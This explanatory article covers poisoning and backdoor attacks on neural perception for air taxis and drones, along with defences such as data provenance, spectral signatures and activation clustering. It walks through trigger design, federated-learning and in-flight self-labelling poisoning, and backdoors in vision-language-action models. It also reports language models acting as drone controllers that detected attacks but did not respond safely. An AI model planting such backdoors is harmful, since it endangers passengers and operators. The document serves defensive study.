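# Protecting air taxi perception from poisoned and backdoored models

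## Air taxis, learned perception and the meaning of resilience

Urban air mobility (UAM) means passenger and cargo flights over cities, mostly by electric aircraft that take off and land vertically (eVTOL). The passenger versions are called air taxis. They fly between vertiports, where they land, take off and charge. Some designs carry a pilot, and others fly without one under supervision from the ground. An aircraft with no pilot still has to find the landing pad, work out its own position and detect obstacles. Engineers call these tasks perception, which means turning sensor data into information about the world.

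Neural networks are good at perception, but they learn their behaviour from examples rather than having it programmed line by line. A part of the aircraft's system that learns this way is called a learned component, or a "machine learning constituent" in aviation standards. Anyone who can alter the training examples or the finished network can alter what the aircraft perceives.

### One landing, from camera to motors

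In *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Bansal, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated a small tiltrotor, much smaller than an air taxi, landing on a rooftop helipad. The aircraft starts roughly 46 metres above the helipad, and a camera on its underside photographs the scene below.

The image goes to a neural network, the only learned step in the chain. The network is a version of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. Bansal and colleagues trained it on aerial photographs from Google Earth with a box marked around each helipad, and added synthetic night and heavy-rain versions. For each new image, the network outputs a box around the helipad.

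Next comes geometry. The software takes the centre of the box and uses the camera's optics, its mounting and the known height of the pad to convert that pixel into a point in the world. For a camera that looks straight down, the arithmetic fits on one line:

$$x = \frac{h\,u}{f}$$

Here *u* is the pad's distance from the image centre in pixels, *h* the height above the pad, *f* the focal length in pixels and *x* the sideways distance to the pad in metres. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a box 100 pixels out of place moves the landing point by 4.6 metres at a height of 46 metres. The formula gives as definite an answer for a false box as for a correct one. Bansal and colleagues used a spread of 1.5 metres in each direction when they simulated an uncertain pad position, so that the target stayed on the pad.

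In the guidance step that follows, the A* search algorithm looks for the lowest-scoring route to the landing point through a three-dimensional grid, adding the score of the path so far to an estimated score for the rest. It allows only six moves: forward, backward, left, right, up and down. In the last step, flight control, an autopilot receives the route as waypoints and adjusts the motors by a fixed rule that reacts to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Neither step involves learning.

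Bansal and colleagues used ten simulated flights per scenario to compute an envelope of positions the aircraft could reach. The envelope stayed clear of obstacles and converged on the landing pad. However, the simulation provided perfect knowledge of the obstacles, and the detector had not been tampered with. With a tampered detector, the same planner and autopilot would fly the aircraft to the wrong place just as accurately.

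Other designs also use a network to help locate the aircraft. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, by Theau and Ducoffe at Airbus (2026), studies a runway landing system in which a network locates the four corners of the runway and a conventional solver calculates the aircraft's position from them. On 1,000 images, the median position error was 2.2% when the solver used the true corners and 5.9%, or about 200 metres, when it used the network's, so much of the error came from the network. The runways were kilometres away, and the figures do not transfer to a landing pad a few dozen metres below the aircraft.

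A landing system would rarely rely on the camera alone. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, attach an uncertainty ellipse to each runway corner so that later software can weigh the camera's estimate against other sensors. The Kalman filter, a common tool for this, gives more weight to less uncertain estimates. Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility*, write that eVTOL navigation usually uses it to combine satellite positions with inertial sensor readings. Learning can also extend beyond runway detection. *LARD 2.0* (2026) describes research systems that go from detecting the runway to estimating position and then to guidance.

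An aircraft can land by camera without any learned component. In the flight trials of *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility* (2023), a fixed algorithm computed the camera's position from the corners of a printed square code at each vertiport. Such a system has no training data to corrupt, but it needs a marker in plain view on every pad and does not help with unexpected obstacles.

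### What flies at the end of 2026

The Chinese manufacturer EHang has gone furthest with pilotless air taxis. Its two-seat EH216-S holds Chinese type, production and airworthiness certificates, and a joint venture in the city of Hefei holds the operating certificate. In *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL*, 闫 (2026) reports that, according to a company executive, the aircraft has made more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights there.

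Sources disagree on whether this amounts to a commercial service. EHang (2026) describes "routine commercial trial services" in Guangzhou and Hefei. 吴 (2026), in *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*, reported in August that the Hefei site was still in trial operation and lacked approval to sell tickets to the public. A serious accident in June involving another kind of aircraft, a piloted light one, had made regulators more cautious. In late November, the German investor report *EHang Aktie* still said that regular paid flights in China were arriving more slowly than the company had hoped. The flights can be very simple. Africanews' *Japan* describes a demonstration near Mount Fuji that carried one passenger 380 metres along a pre-programmed route.

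Joby and Archer plan to begin passenger flights in the United States in 2027, with pilots on board. AVweb reported in November that both companies still had flight tests to complete and that neither had the full type certificate the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires for routine commercial service.

Few passenger aircraft seem to depend on learned perception yet. An aircraft on a pre-programmed route has less need for a neural network, though it could still use one to land, and a pilot can see outside directly. Even Wisk, which is developing a pilotless air taxi in the United States, has chosen rule-based flight control. Research on poisoned perception in air taxis is largely preparation for future aircraft, and most of its evidence comes from image classifiers and small drones.

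### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues tested it on images of landing pads in *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (2025). They flew a drone over various pads, extracted more than 5,000 images from the video and added a small chessboard pattern to 30% of the training images. They gave those images wrong labels, such as "unsafe" for a safe landing zone. During training, the model learned to associate the pattern with the wrong label.

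The result is a backdoor, or Trojan, which is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger is present. The trigger here is the chessboard, but it can be any pattern or condition in the input, including one that occurs without the attacker's help. With a painted trigger, the attacker has to act twice, first on the training data and later at the vertiport. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), an early account of the method, describes the same two steps of poisoning training samples and later presenting inputs that contain the trigger. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) points out that an attacker can also create a backdoor by changing the training procedure or editing the finished model directly.

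Researchers measure a backdoor by its clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model handles correctly, and in the landing-pad experiment it was 96.4%. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Ahmari and colleagues instead report accuracy on triggered images, which was 73.3%. The model therefore got about 27% of those images wrong, and the attack success rate cannot have been higher than that. An attacker wants high clean accuracy as well as a high attack success rate, because a developer who tests only on ordinary images sees only the clean accuracy.

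Two other attacks can look the same from the cabin. In an adversarial attack, the attacker leaves the model alone and alters what the camera sees during the flight, for example with a printed patch, which Ghazanfari and colleagues list among the threats to visual sensors. In satellite-navigation spoofing, the attacker broadcasts false signals that give the aircraft a wrong position. Signal checks and redundant sensors can reduce this threat without anyone examining a neural network.

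### Failure conditions and the one-in-a-billion target

A mislabelled landing pad may delay the passengers by a few minutes or kill them, depending on what the aircraft does next. Aviation safety engineering starts from that consequence. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft and its occupants caused by one or more failures, and it is graded by severity, from no safety effect through minor, major and hazardous to catastrophic. The training firm Sassofia (2023) defines a catastrophic condition as one that causes multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

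The worse the effect, the rarer it must be. *AC 25.1309-1*, an encyclopedia entry on the FAA's guidance for large aeroplanes, puts the ceiling for a major condition at one in 100,000 flight hours and for a catastrophic one at one in a billion. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains where the second figure comes from. The overall goal is less than one accident in ten million hours. If a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each kill, every one of them gets a hundredth of the allowance:

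$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

The European Union's regulator plans to apply the same figure to eVTOL aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas. The figure means that a catastrophic condition should be so unlikely that nobody expects it to occur during the whole service life of all aircraft of the type (Sassofia, 2024).

No test programme can show this directly. After *n* flight hours without a catastrophe, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*, so direct proof would take three billion catastrophe-free hours. EHang's aircraft had made nearly 100,000 flights by August 2026. Even if every flight had lasted a full hour and none had ended in catastrophe, the record would support only a rate below 3 in 100,000 hours, which is 30,000 times the target.

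Regulators therefore also look at how developers build each part. Each part has a design assurance level (DAL), from A to E, that sets how rigorously developers must specify, build and check it. Level A applies where failure could be catastrophic, and level E where failure has no safety effect. A pad detector whose error could by itself bring down the aircraft would be level A, and regulators are not yet ready to approve learned components for that role. The level can be lower if something independent would catch the error.

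A separate rule forbids any single failure from being catastrophic, and designers usually meet it with redundancy. Its weakness is common-cause failure, where redundant parts fail for the same reason. For example, two landing pad detectors trained on the same poisoned photographs could fail together.

A failure rate per flight hour is poorly suited to deliberate attacks because it describes random failures, whereas an attacker can choose which flight to target. The list of terms that Sassofia reproduces defines an "event" as something originating outside the aircraft, such as a gust or a bird strike, and explicitly excludes sabotage.

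### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is the narrower idea, and it has an exact form. Theau and Ducoffe call a landing system robust for a given image if

$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta} \lVert \hat{y}(\theta) - y \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

where *y* is the aircraft's true position, *ŷ*(*θ*) the system's estimate after disturbance *θ*, and *ε* the largest error that the designers will accept. Everything hangs on Θ, the set of disturbances that somebody thought to include. In their study it held camera roll and changes of contrast. A detector could pass for every roll angle and every contrast setting and still contain a backdoor, since no chessboard is in the set.

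Resilience concerns disturbances outside the set a system was designed to handle. Erik Hollnagel, one of the founders of resilience engineering, calls a system resilient if it can adjust how it works before, during or after a disturbance and so keep doing what people need it to do. He says this takes the abilities to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. The "system" includes people and organisations. At a vertiport, responding might mean breaking off a landing, and learning might mean an engineer tracing a bad approach back to a batch of training images.

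Security engineers use a similar definition. Special Publication 800-160 Volume 2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes cyber resiliency as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and other adverse conditions. It assumes that a capable attacker will sometimes get in. That assumption suits backdoors, since the compromise may be years old when the aircraft first flies. A compromised server can go offline, but an air taxi in flight has to withstand the attack until it can land, and it has to land soon. The EH216-S covers about 30 kilometres on a charge at up to 120 kilometres an hour, which gives it about 15 minutes at full speed.

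The defences against poisoning correspond roughly to the two schemes. A run-time monitor checks a component during flight and flags untrustworthy output. A simpler control function or manoeuvre, called the fallback, then takes over.

| Line of defence | What it contributes | NIST goal | Hollnagel's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the data | Keeps corrupted examples out of training | Anticipate | Anticipate |
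| Robust training | Limits the effect of those that get in | Withstand | Anticipate |
| Inspection of the model | Finds or removes a backdoor before flight | Anticipate | Monitor |
| Run-time monitor and fallback | Catches bad output and hands over control | Withstand | Monitor, respond |
| Redundancy | Supplies a second, independent answer | Withstand | Respond |
| Certification | Demands evidence before service begins | Anticipate | Anticipate |
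| Recovery | Grounds, repairs and returns the fleet | Recover, adapt | Respond, learn |

Only the last row deals with recovery, and robust training mainly serves robustness in the strict sense. Some training methods come with a provable bound, a mathematical guarantee that a stated amount of poisoning cannot change an output. Machine learning papers often call a model with such a bound "certified". In aviation, certification is official approval that an aircraft or its equipment meets the safety rules, and a provable bound on one network is at most a small part of the evidence for it. Another part is learning assurance, the planned work developers do to show that they have found and corrected errors in training.

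## How tampered models fail, and what drone experiments show

Many people handle a landing-pad detector before it flies, and an attacker needs access at only one point. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri sort attacks by whether they target the data, the training or the running system. For an air taxi, an attacker could tamper at seven points between the first photograph and the latest software update.

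### Where tampering can enter

| Entry point | Who has access | What the aircraft maker could see |
|---|---|---|
| Collected images | Camera crews, vertiport staff, anyone who can mark a pad or intercept the upload | Every image, but not everything that happened to it on the way |
| Outsourced labels | The labelling firm and its staff | Images and labels side by side, if someone checks them by hand |
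| Simulated data | The simulator's vendor and the suppliers of its 3D models | The finished images, and the source files only if the vendor shares them |
| Pre-trained networks | Whoever published the network, and the site that hosts it | Millions of numbers, usually without the images behind them |
| Shared training across operators | Every operator that takes part | Each operator's changes to the network, but not its images |
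| Conversion to flight hardware | The supplier of the conversion software and the engineers who run it | Both versions of the network, and any difference in their answers on test images |
| Updates | Staff who build and deliver them, or anyone near the flight path if the network learns in flight | Its own releases, and in-flight changes only if the aircraft sends them back |

An attacker can corrupt the collected images without breaking into the maker's computers. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which deals with road vehicles, covers attackers who take control of the data pipeline during collection. Someone could also lay a pattern beside a landing pad on the day of a survey flight. The camera would then record a real scene, so a check for altered files would find nothing wrong.

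A model trained on wrong labels can still have high overall accuracy. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), whose experiments concern sound, extends this point to infrared cameras. Pedestrians are rare in the training frames, so an attacker who relabels a small fraction of them as background could suppress pedestrian detection and barely change overall accuracy. The same could happen with cranes near a vertiport. If cranes appear in 1% of the test images, a classifier that misses every one loses only one percentage point of accuracy. Checking labels by hand would catch this attack, but not every attack. *DETOUR* (2026), a paper on backdoors in object detectors, describes earlier work in which the attacker leaves the labels consistent with the images.

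The maker can inspect every image in a simulated dataset and still have little to compare it with. According to *LARD 2.0*, research on camera-based landing typically relies on proprietary data or a single simulator, and rarely explains in detail how the dataset was made. Rendered objects can also serve as triggers. In *6DAttack* (2025), the attacker inserts a computer-generated object into ordinary photographs. Such an object would look less out of place in fully computer-generated images.

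Few developers train a vision network from scratch. Ahmari and colleagues started their landing-pad experiment with VGG16, a network that others had already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. For the first 120 passes through the training images, they froze VGG16 and trained only the new layers on top. For another 120 passes, they also adjusted its last four layers. The earlier layers stayed as downloaded and could contain a backdoor from poisoned images. A backdoor could also come from direct edits to the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, according to the documentation of TrojAI, a US research programme on detecting Trojans.

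In shared training, usually called federated learning, each operator trains a copy of the network on its own images and sends only the changed weights to a server, which combines them into a common model. This keeps each company's footage private, but it also prevents anyone at the server from checking the footage for a chessboard. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) proposes this kind of training for landing systems, so the risk is relevant to aircraft.

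Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LBKD*, studied backdoors in shared training for low-altitude aircraft. Earlier attacks had worked poorly through small participants, which have too little data and computing power to learn the backdoor well. Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who had obtained one participant's model and data, and who made up the shortfall with samples from a language model and help from a larger network. The attack's success rate was up to 75.4% better than that of existing methods, and in some cases it stayed above 90% despite defences. A maker that shares training with three airlines it knows is better placed than a server that accepts contributions from thousands of drones, because it can at least ask to inspect an airline's data after something looks wrong.

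Conversion shrinks the network to fit the aircraft's computer, and this step can activate a backdoor that was dormant in the original. Each time the maker retrains the network for an update, attackers get another chance to use all the earlier entry points. The update must also be delivered to the aircraft. Ghazanfari and colleagues list supply-chain malware and tampering during navigation database uploads among the threats to eVTOL aircraft, and an updated network could travel through similar channels.

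### The landing-pad experiment

The experiment by Ahmari and colleagues is the closest of these studies to an air taxi's landing task. They used more than 5,000 images, taken at different angles and in different light, with 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for the final test. The trigger, a chessboard, appeared in 30% of the training images, or roughly 900. They prepared chessboards of three sizes and chose the smallest, 5×5, because it caused errors and was hard to notice. The model trained on these images was 96.4% accurate on clean images and 73.3% accurate on triggered ones.

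The experiment provides no evidence about DroNet, a well-known drone navigation network, although the abstract says that the experiment used it. Ahmari's *Evaluating Trojan Attack Vulnerabilities in Autonomous Landing Systems for Urban Air Mobility*, a symposium abstract with the same figures, also names DroNet. But the network that the paper describes is VGG16 with new layers on top, and it sorts pictures of landing pads. *A Survey of Offline and Online Learning-Based Algorithms for Multirotor UAVs* (2024) explains that DroNet steers small drones through city streets. It was trained on more than 70,000 images taken from cars and from a bicycle's handlebars, and it outputs a steering value and a probability of collision that determines the drone's forward speed.

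The 23-point drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because a chessboard on a landing pad might confuse an untampered network too, for instance by covering part of the pad's marking. The researchers could have checked this by training the same network on clean images and testing it on triggered ones, but they report no such test. The backdoor would explain about 17 of the 23 points if the clean network had scored 90% on triggered images, but fewer than two if it had scored 75%.

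The attack success rate, which Ahmari and colleagues do not report, can be at most about 27%, and that is low for so much poison. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DropVLA*, attacked a model that controls a robot arm. They reached success rates between 98.67% and 99.83% after poisoning only 0.31% of the training episodes. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the poisoned share matters to anyone who has to find the poison. Suppose a reviewer draws 20 training examples at random. With 30% poisoned, the chance that at least one of them is poisoned is

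$$1 - 0.7^{20} \approx 99.9\%$$

If 0.31% of the data is poisoned, the chance is about 6%. A data check that works on the landing-pad images could therefore fail against an attacker who poisons a smaller share of the data.

The clean accuracy may also be inflated. The images are video frames, and neighbouring frames look almost the same. Ahmari and colleagues do not say whether they kept all the frames of each pad together when they split the data. If they did not, the training set contained near-copies of the test images, and 96.4% overstates how well the network would do at an unfamiliar vertiport.

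The researchers report only overall accuracy, without separating the two possible mistakes. Rejecting a safe pad sends the aircraft elsewhere, which is dangerous mainly when the battery is low, while accepting an unsafe pad may put the aircraft down on an obstacle. The network in this experiment never controlled an aircraft. In the abstract, the researchers also promise a framework for identifying infected models, but the paper describes only how they built and tested the infected one, and they tried no defence.

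Some earlier evidence comes from a 2024 study in *IEEE Access* led by Mynuddin, one of the paper's co-authors, which used custom datasets to reveal Trojan behaviour in drone navigation. Ahmari and colleagues write that this work needs further adaptation for air taxis, which must react in real time with limited computing power. No independent team has yet repeated the landing-pad result with an untampered network for comparison.

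### When the output is a position

A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but a position estimate can be off by any amount, so researchers must decide how close it has to be to the attacker's target to count as a successful attack. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows how much this threshold can affect the measured success rate. The attack was meant to make a car's steering network turn right by 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees), and any output within 0.52 radians (about 30 degrees) of that target counted as a success. By that measure, about a third of the triggered images counted as successes before anyone had tampered with the network.

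*Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) avoids the threshold by measuring the average distance from the attacker's target, called the attack error:

$$\text{AE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert f(x_i') - t\rVert$$

Here *f*(*x*ᵢ′) is the network's output for the triggered image *i*, *t* is the output the attacker wants, and *n* is the number of triggered images. A small attack error means a precise attack, but even an imprecise attack on a landing system could do harm. For example, if the attacker wants to move the landing point by five metres and moves it by four, the attack error is one metre and the aircraft may still miss the pad.

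A false position can also look more plausible than a false class. The attack in *6DAttack* makes a network report an object's position and orientation with an offset the attacker chooses, while its performance on clean images stays about the same. The attacker changes a few training samples and publishes the dataset or the trained model online, without access to the victim's training. A landing system with this backdoor would still report a pad in roughly the right place, so software that rejects absurd positions would not catch a modest offset.

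Numerical backdoors do not always work well. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) tested them on networks that predict the paths of road vehicles, with braking as one of the triggers. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the predicted path was on average more than 6.4 metres from the one the attacker wanted. That was only about two metres closer than the prediction of a network trained without the trigger.

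In systems that find corners first and then calculate a position from them, an attacker may need to corrupt only one corner. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) examines this case for runways, where the position solver uses a corner with an undetected fault along with the others. The usual error bound does not cover such a fault because it assumes random noise around the true corners. In a simplified example, software takes the centre of a landing pad as the average of its four corners, so shifting one corner by 40 pixels shifts the centre by 10. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a height of 46 metres, that is 46 centimetres on the ground.

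Object detectors can fail in further ways because they report both what an object is and where it is. *BadDet+* (2026) traces this line of research to a 2022 paper that defined four attacks. An attacker can make the detector report an object that isn't there, miss a real one, misclassify one object, or misclassify every object in the picture. Over a vertiport, the detector could report a nonexistent landing pad or miss a crane.

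### Triggers outside the computer

Ahmari and colleagues inserted their chessboard into the image files, so it always reached the network in the intended form. A painted chessboard would have to stay recognisable through the air, the lens and the software that resizes the image. With the same camera and formula as before, a chessboard half a metre wide covers 11 pixels from a height of 46 metres. If the original image is 2,000 pixels wide, shrinking it to the 224 pixels that VGG16 received reduces the whole chessboard to about one pixel, and its squares disappear. The squares would only become visible about five metres above the pad, when each covers about two pixels. To get the same view from 46 metres, the attacker would need a chessboard about four and a half metres wide, which vertiport staff would almost certainly notice. An attacker could use a smaller chessboard against a network that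 accepts larger images.

*BadDet+* cites work by Doan and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors trained with synthetic triggers work poorly on real traffic signs. They improved the results by adding pictures of physical triggers to the training data. According to *CIS-BA* (2025), a weakness of digital triggers in real-world use is that they require editing images. Researchers have therefore turned to using objects that a camera can see from many sides as triggers, including T-shirts and a basketball.

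Recent work makes triggers less dependent on the viewpoint. *DETOUR* aims in part to create a backdoor in an object detector that responds to the trigger in several fields of view and anywhere in the image. *BEAT* (Zhan, 2026) describes an attack on vision-language agents, which combine image recognition with a language model to decide what to do. The attack succeeded up to 80% of the time and also worked when the trigger was in an unfamiliar place. None of these experiments involved an aircraft descending towards a pad, where the trigger grows steadily in the image while rotor wash, shadows and rain change its appearance.

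A fixed physical trigger also gives the attacker little control over timing. *FIGhost* (2025), which uses fluorescent ink on traffic signs, notes that such a trigger affects everyone who passes and that someone has to return to remove it. At a vertiport, a painted pattern would affect every arriving aircraft that uses the tampered model. That increases the possible harm but also gives investigators several similar failures at one location.

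Some triggers avoid these optical problems. *StepTrigger* (2026) describes a backdoor in legged robots that depends on the state of the robot's contact with the ground. An equivalent for an air taxi might be a certain height or rate of descent, if the network receives that information. Inspecting the vertiport for suspicious patterns would not reveal such a trigger.

### From a wrong frame to a wrong landing

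A landing system takes many pictures during a descent, and one wrong answer need not move the aircraft far. Suppose the navigation software moves its estimate of the pad's position a fixed fraction *K* of the way towards each new camera measurement. If the camera is wrong by the same distance *d* in *n* successive frames, the error in the estimate becomes

$$e_n = d\left(1-(1-K)^n\right)$$

With *K* = 0.1 and a camera error of five metres, one bad frame shifts the estimate by 0.5 metres, ten by 3.3 metres and thirty by 4.8 metres. At ten frames a second, the trigger must work for one to three seconds to cause the larger shifts, and the aircraft then needs time to fly to the wrong place. Other sensors would pull the estimate back, unless the attacker deceives them as well.

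The geometry of a descent also weakens simple attacks. An error of 100 pixels equals 4.6 metres on the ground at the start of the descent, but only one metre from a height of 10 metres and 20 centimetres from a height of two metres. A backdoor that always shifts the box by the same number of pixels would therefore lose most of its effect before touchdown. A false pad at a fixed spot on the ground does not lose its effect this way, because the detector can keep pointing to the same spot as the aircraft comes down.

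The network's answer moves the aircraft, and the movement changes the next image, which control engineers call a closed loop. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the effect with real drones that follow a person. Such a drone keeps its distance by keeping the box that its tracking network draws around the person the same size. The researchers printed an umbrella with a pattern that made the network draw the box too small. The drone flew closer to compensate, which made the person look larger, so the pattern had to shrink the box again from the new distance. Earlier attacks on tracking networks did not account for this feedback.

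Xie and colleagues' attack succeeded in every closed-loop test on a drone they built themselves, with a tracking network they knew in full. It also caused captures or crashes in demonstrations with commercial drones from DJI and HoverAir. The attack used no backdoor, since nobody had tampered with the network's training. It still shows that a persistent perception error can pass through ordinary flight control and bring down a real aircraft, although these were small consumer drones that typically track people from within 20 metres.

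The direction of the error matters as much as its persistence. *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) criticises earlier attacks on DroNet that only pushed its output away from the correct answer. An attacker who cannot choose the direction might even improve the drone's flight by accident.

Robot researchers have built backdoors that steer a movement gradually. In *SilentDrift*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) attacked a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. They poisoned only the phase in which a simulated robot arm approaches its target, and shaped the deviation to begin and end with no sudden change in speed or acceleration, so a monitor that looks only for jumps would have little to detect. With less than 2% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 93.2%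 of the time, and the robot still completed 95.3% of its clean tasks.

The attack in *SilentDrift*, however, relies on the robot planning several movements at once and not using new images until it has finished them. A landing system that recalculates the pad's position from every image has less time to drift unnoticed.

Similar models could one day fly drones, but backdoor tests have so far focused on other robots. *AttackVLA* (2025) found that all existing backdoors in vision-language-action models came from poisoned data, and added one designed to make a robot carry out a long sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. *α³-SecBench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) tested 23 language models as drone decision-makers under simulated attack. Overall scores ranged from 12.9% to 57.1%, and many models detected a problem but did not respond safely. The researchers attacked only through the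 information the models received during the mission and planted no backdoors, so the scores do not measure how a tampered model would behave.

The closest evidence that a backdoor can bring down an aircraft comes from simulation. Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues (2026), in *FIRA*, created 48 crashes of a small quadcopter to test a method of investigating accidents. Twelve of the crashes involved automatic landing. The drones ran PX4 or ArduPilot, two widely used autopilots. For each type of mission, the researchers first trained a network on 600 to 1,000 simulated camera frames. In flight, the drone collected new frames in batches of 32, labelled them itself and used them to keep training the network.

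In the landing missions, the simulated attacker placed a visual trigger near the correct pad. After detecting the pad, the network used its own predictions to label new frames, and so learned to recognise the trigger as a valid pad. The attacker never touched the drone's software or the original training data. A manufacturer could block this route by switching off learning in flight, but the network could then not adapt between releases.

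Huang and colleagues set out to produce crashes and then investigate them, so their 48 cases cannot be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed. The obstacle-avoidance missions show how a second sensor can help plant a backdoor. In these missions, a distance sensor supplied the labels for the camera images. The attacker put triggers on obstacles below the flight path, where the sensor correctly reported a clear way ahead, and the network learned to associate the trigger with free space. Both sensors were working properly during training, so comparing their readings would have revealed no fault.

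## Controlling and filtering the training data

The maker's earliest chance to stop poisoning is before training, when it can control where its images come from and search the finished dataset for poison. Controlling the sources works even if nobody knows what the trigger looks like, but it depends on the honesty of people the maker may never meet. Filtering requires less trust, but it relies on assumptions about what poison looks like, which an attacker can violate.

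### Provenance, signatures and suppliers

Provenance is the documented origin of data. For a landing-pad image, a useful record lists the camera, the crew, the place and time, the person who labelled it and every later edit. If one source turns out to be compromised, the maker can find every image that came from it. The record alone does not show whether an image is poisoned. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024), a survey of defences from a European standards body, cites a 2017 method that uses provenance to look for poison. However, in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) point out that this method judges data by its effect on the network's performance, so it reveals a backdoor only if the developer has test images containing the trigger.

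Digital signatures protect data after collection. Software computes a short fingerprint of each file, which changes if anyone alters even one pixel, and the collector signs the fingerprints with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can later check that the files haven't changed. This reveals whether files were swapped in storage or in transit. The fingerprints also help protect public datasets that consist of lists of web addresses, where an attacker can buy expired domains and put different images there. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), about $60 is enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its some 400 million images. The maker can sign trained networks in the same way. However, signatures can't reveal poison that was already present when the collector signed the data.

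Supplier checks can reduce that risk. The maker can audit a labelling firm, demand the raw images, or pay a second firm to label the same images independently and then inspect every disagreement. An attacker inside one firm would then struggle to get wrong labels through, although altered images with correct labels would still pass. The checks also have to extend beyond data. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes Trojans hidden in software libraries and in hardware, as well as tampering by companies that train networks for others, none of which an image check would find.

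The maker can also collect a small trusted set of images with its own staff and cameras. Many filters use such a set as a reference for clean data, and they can be very sensitive to contamination in it. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the performance of five such defences collapsed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. Picking clean-looking images out of purchased data is no substitute, because in the same earlier work 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the images that attackers had altered but labelled correctly. In-house collection keeps out a dishonest supplier, but someone could still lay a pattern beside a landing pad before the survey flight. Flying on unannounced dates, over pads that the maker controls, would make that harder.

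### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) proposed one of the first filters for backdoors. A network trained on poisoned data learns to represent the trigger strongly, because the trigger alone is enough to decide the label. The network's internal representations of poisoned images therefore tend to differ from those of clean images with the same label, even if the images look alike.

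The developer first trains a network on the suspect data. For each image *x*, the developer records the output of one of the later layers as a list of numbers, *R*(*x*), called the image's features. Then, for each label, the developer subtracts the average features of all images with that label and finds the direction *v* in which the results vary most, known as the top singular vector. Each image gets a score:

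$$s(x) = \left((R(x)-\bar{R})\cdot v\right)^2$$

Here *R̄* is the average for the label, so the score measures how far the image lies from the average along *v*. The developer deletes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. In one test they added 250 poisoned images to a class, and the network then misclassified 74.2% of triggered test images as the attacker wanted. The filter missed 57 of the poisoned images, but retraining after filtering still cut the misclassification rate to 2%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. In most of the other tests they report, at most ten poisoned images remained after filtering.

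The developer has to estimate the largest share of a class that could be poisoned, and the filter deletes 1.5 times that share. If 300 of a class's 1,000 images are poisoned, matching the 30% that Ahmari and colleagues used across their landing-pad data, and the developer estimates this correctly, the filter deletes 450 images. It therefore loses at least 150 clean images even if it catches all the poisoned ones. Because the developer does not know which class the attacker chose, the filter is applied to every class in the same way, and an unpoisoned class of 1,000 loses 450 clean images. If the developer estimates 5%, the filter deletes 75 images from the poisoned class and leaves at least 225 poisoned ones.

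The share within a class can be much higher than the share in the whole dataset. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the conversion as

$$\frac{p}{q+p}$$

where *p* is the poisoned share of the whole dataset and *q* the class's original share. If an attacker moves 5% of all images into a class that used to make up 10%, a third of that class is poisoned.

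Very small shares cause the opposite problem. Tran and colleagues prove that the poison is separable if

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where *μ*_D and *μ*_W are the average features of the clean and poisoned images, *σ*² is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction, and *ε* is the poisoned share. With 30% poison, the two averages must be about 4.5*σ* apart. With 0.3%, they must be about 45*σ* apart. At smaller distances the proof guarantees nothing, and three poisoned images in a class of 1,000 may leave no visible signature. The filter would still delete four or five images, and they could well be unusual but genuine scenes.

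### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues published activation clustering in the same year, and it also works through one label at a time. The developer takes the output of the network's last hidden layer for each image, compresses it to ten numbers, and uses the standard k-means algorithm to sort the images into two groups. This separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy on handwritten digits with 10% poison, and perfectly on traffic signs with 15% and 33% poison.

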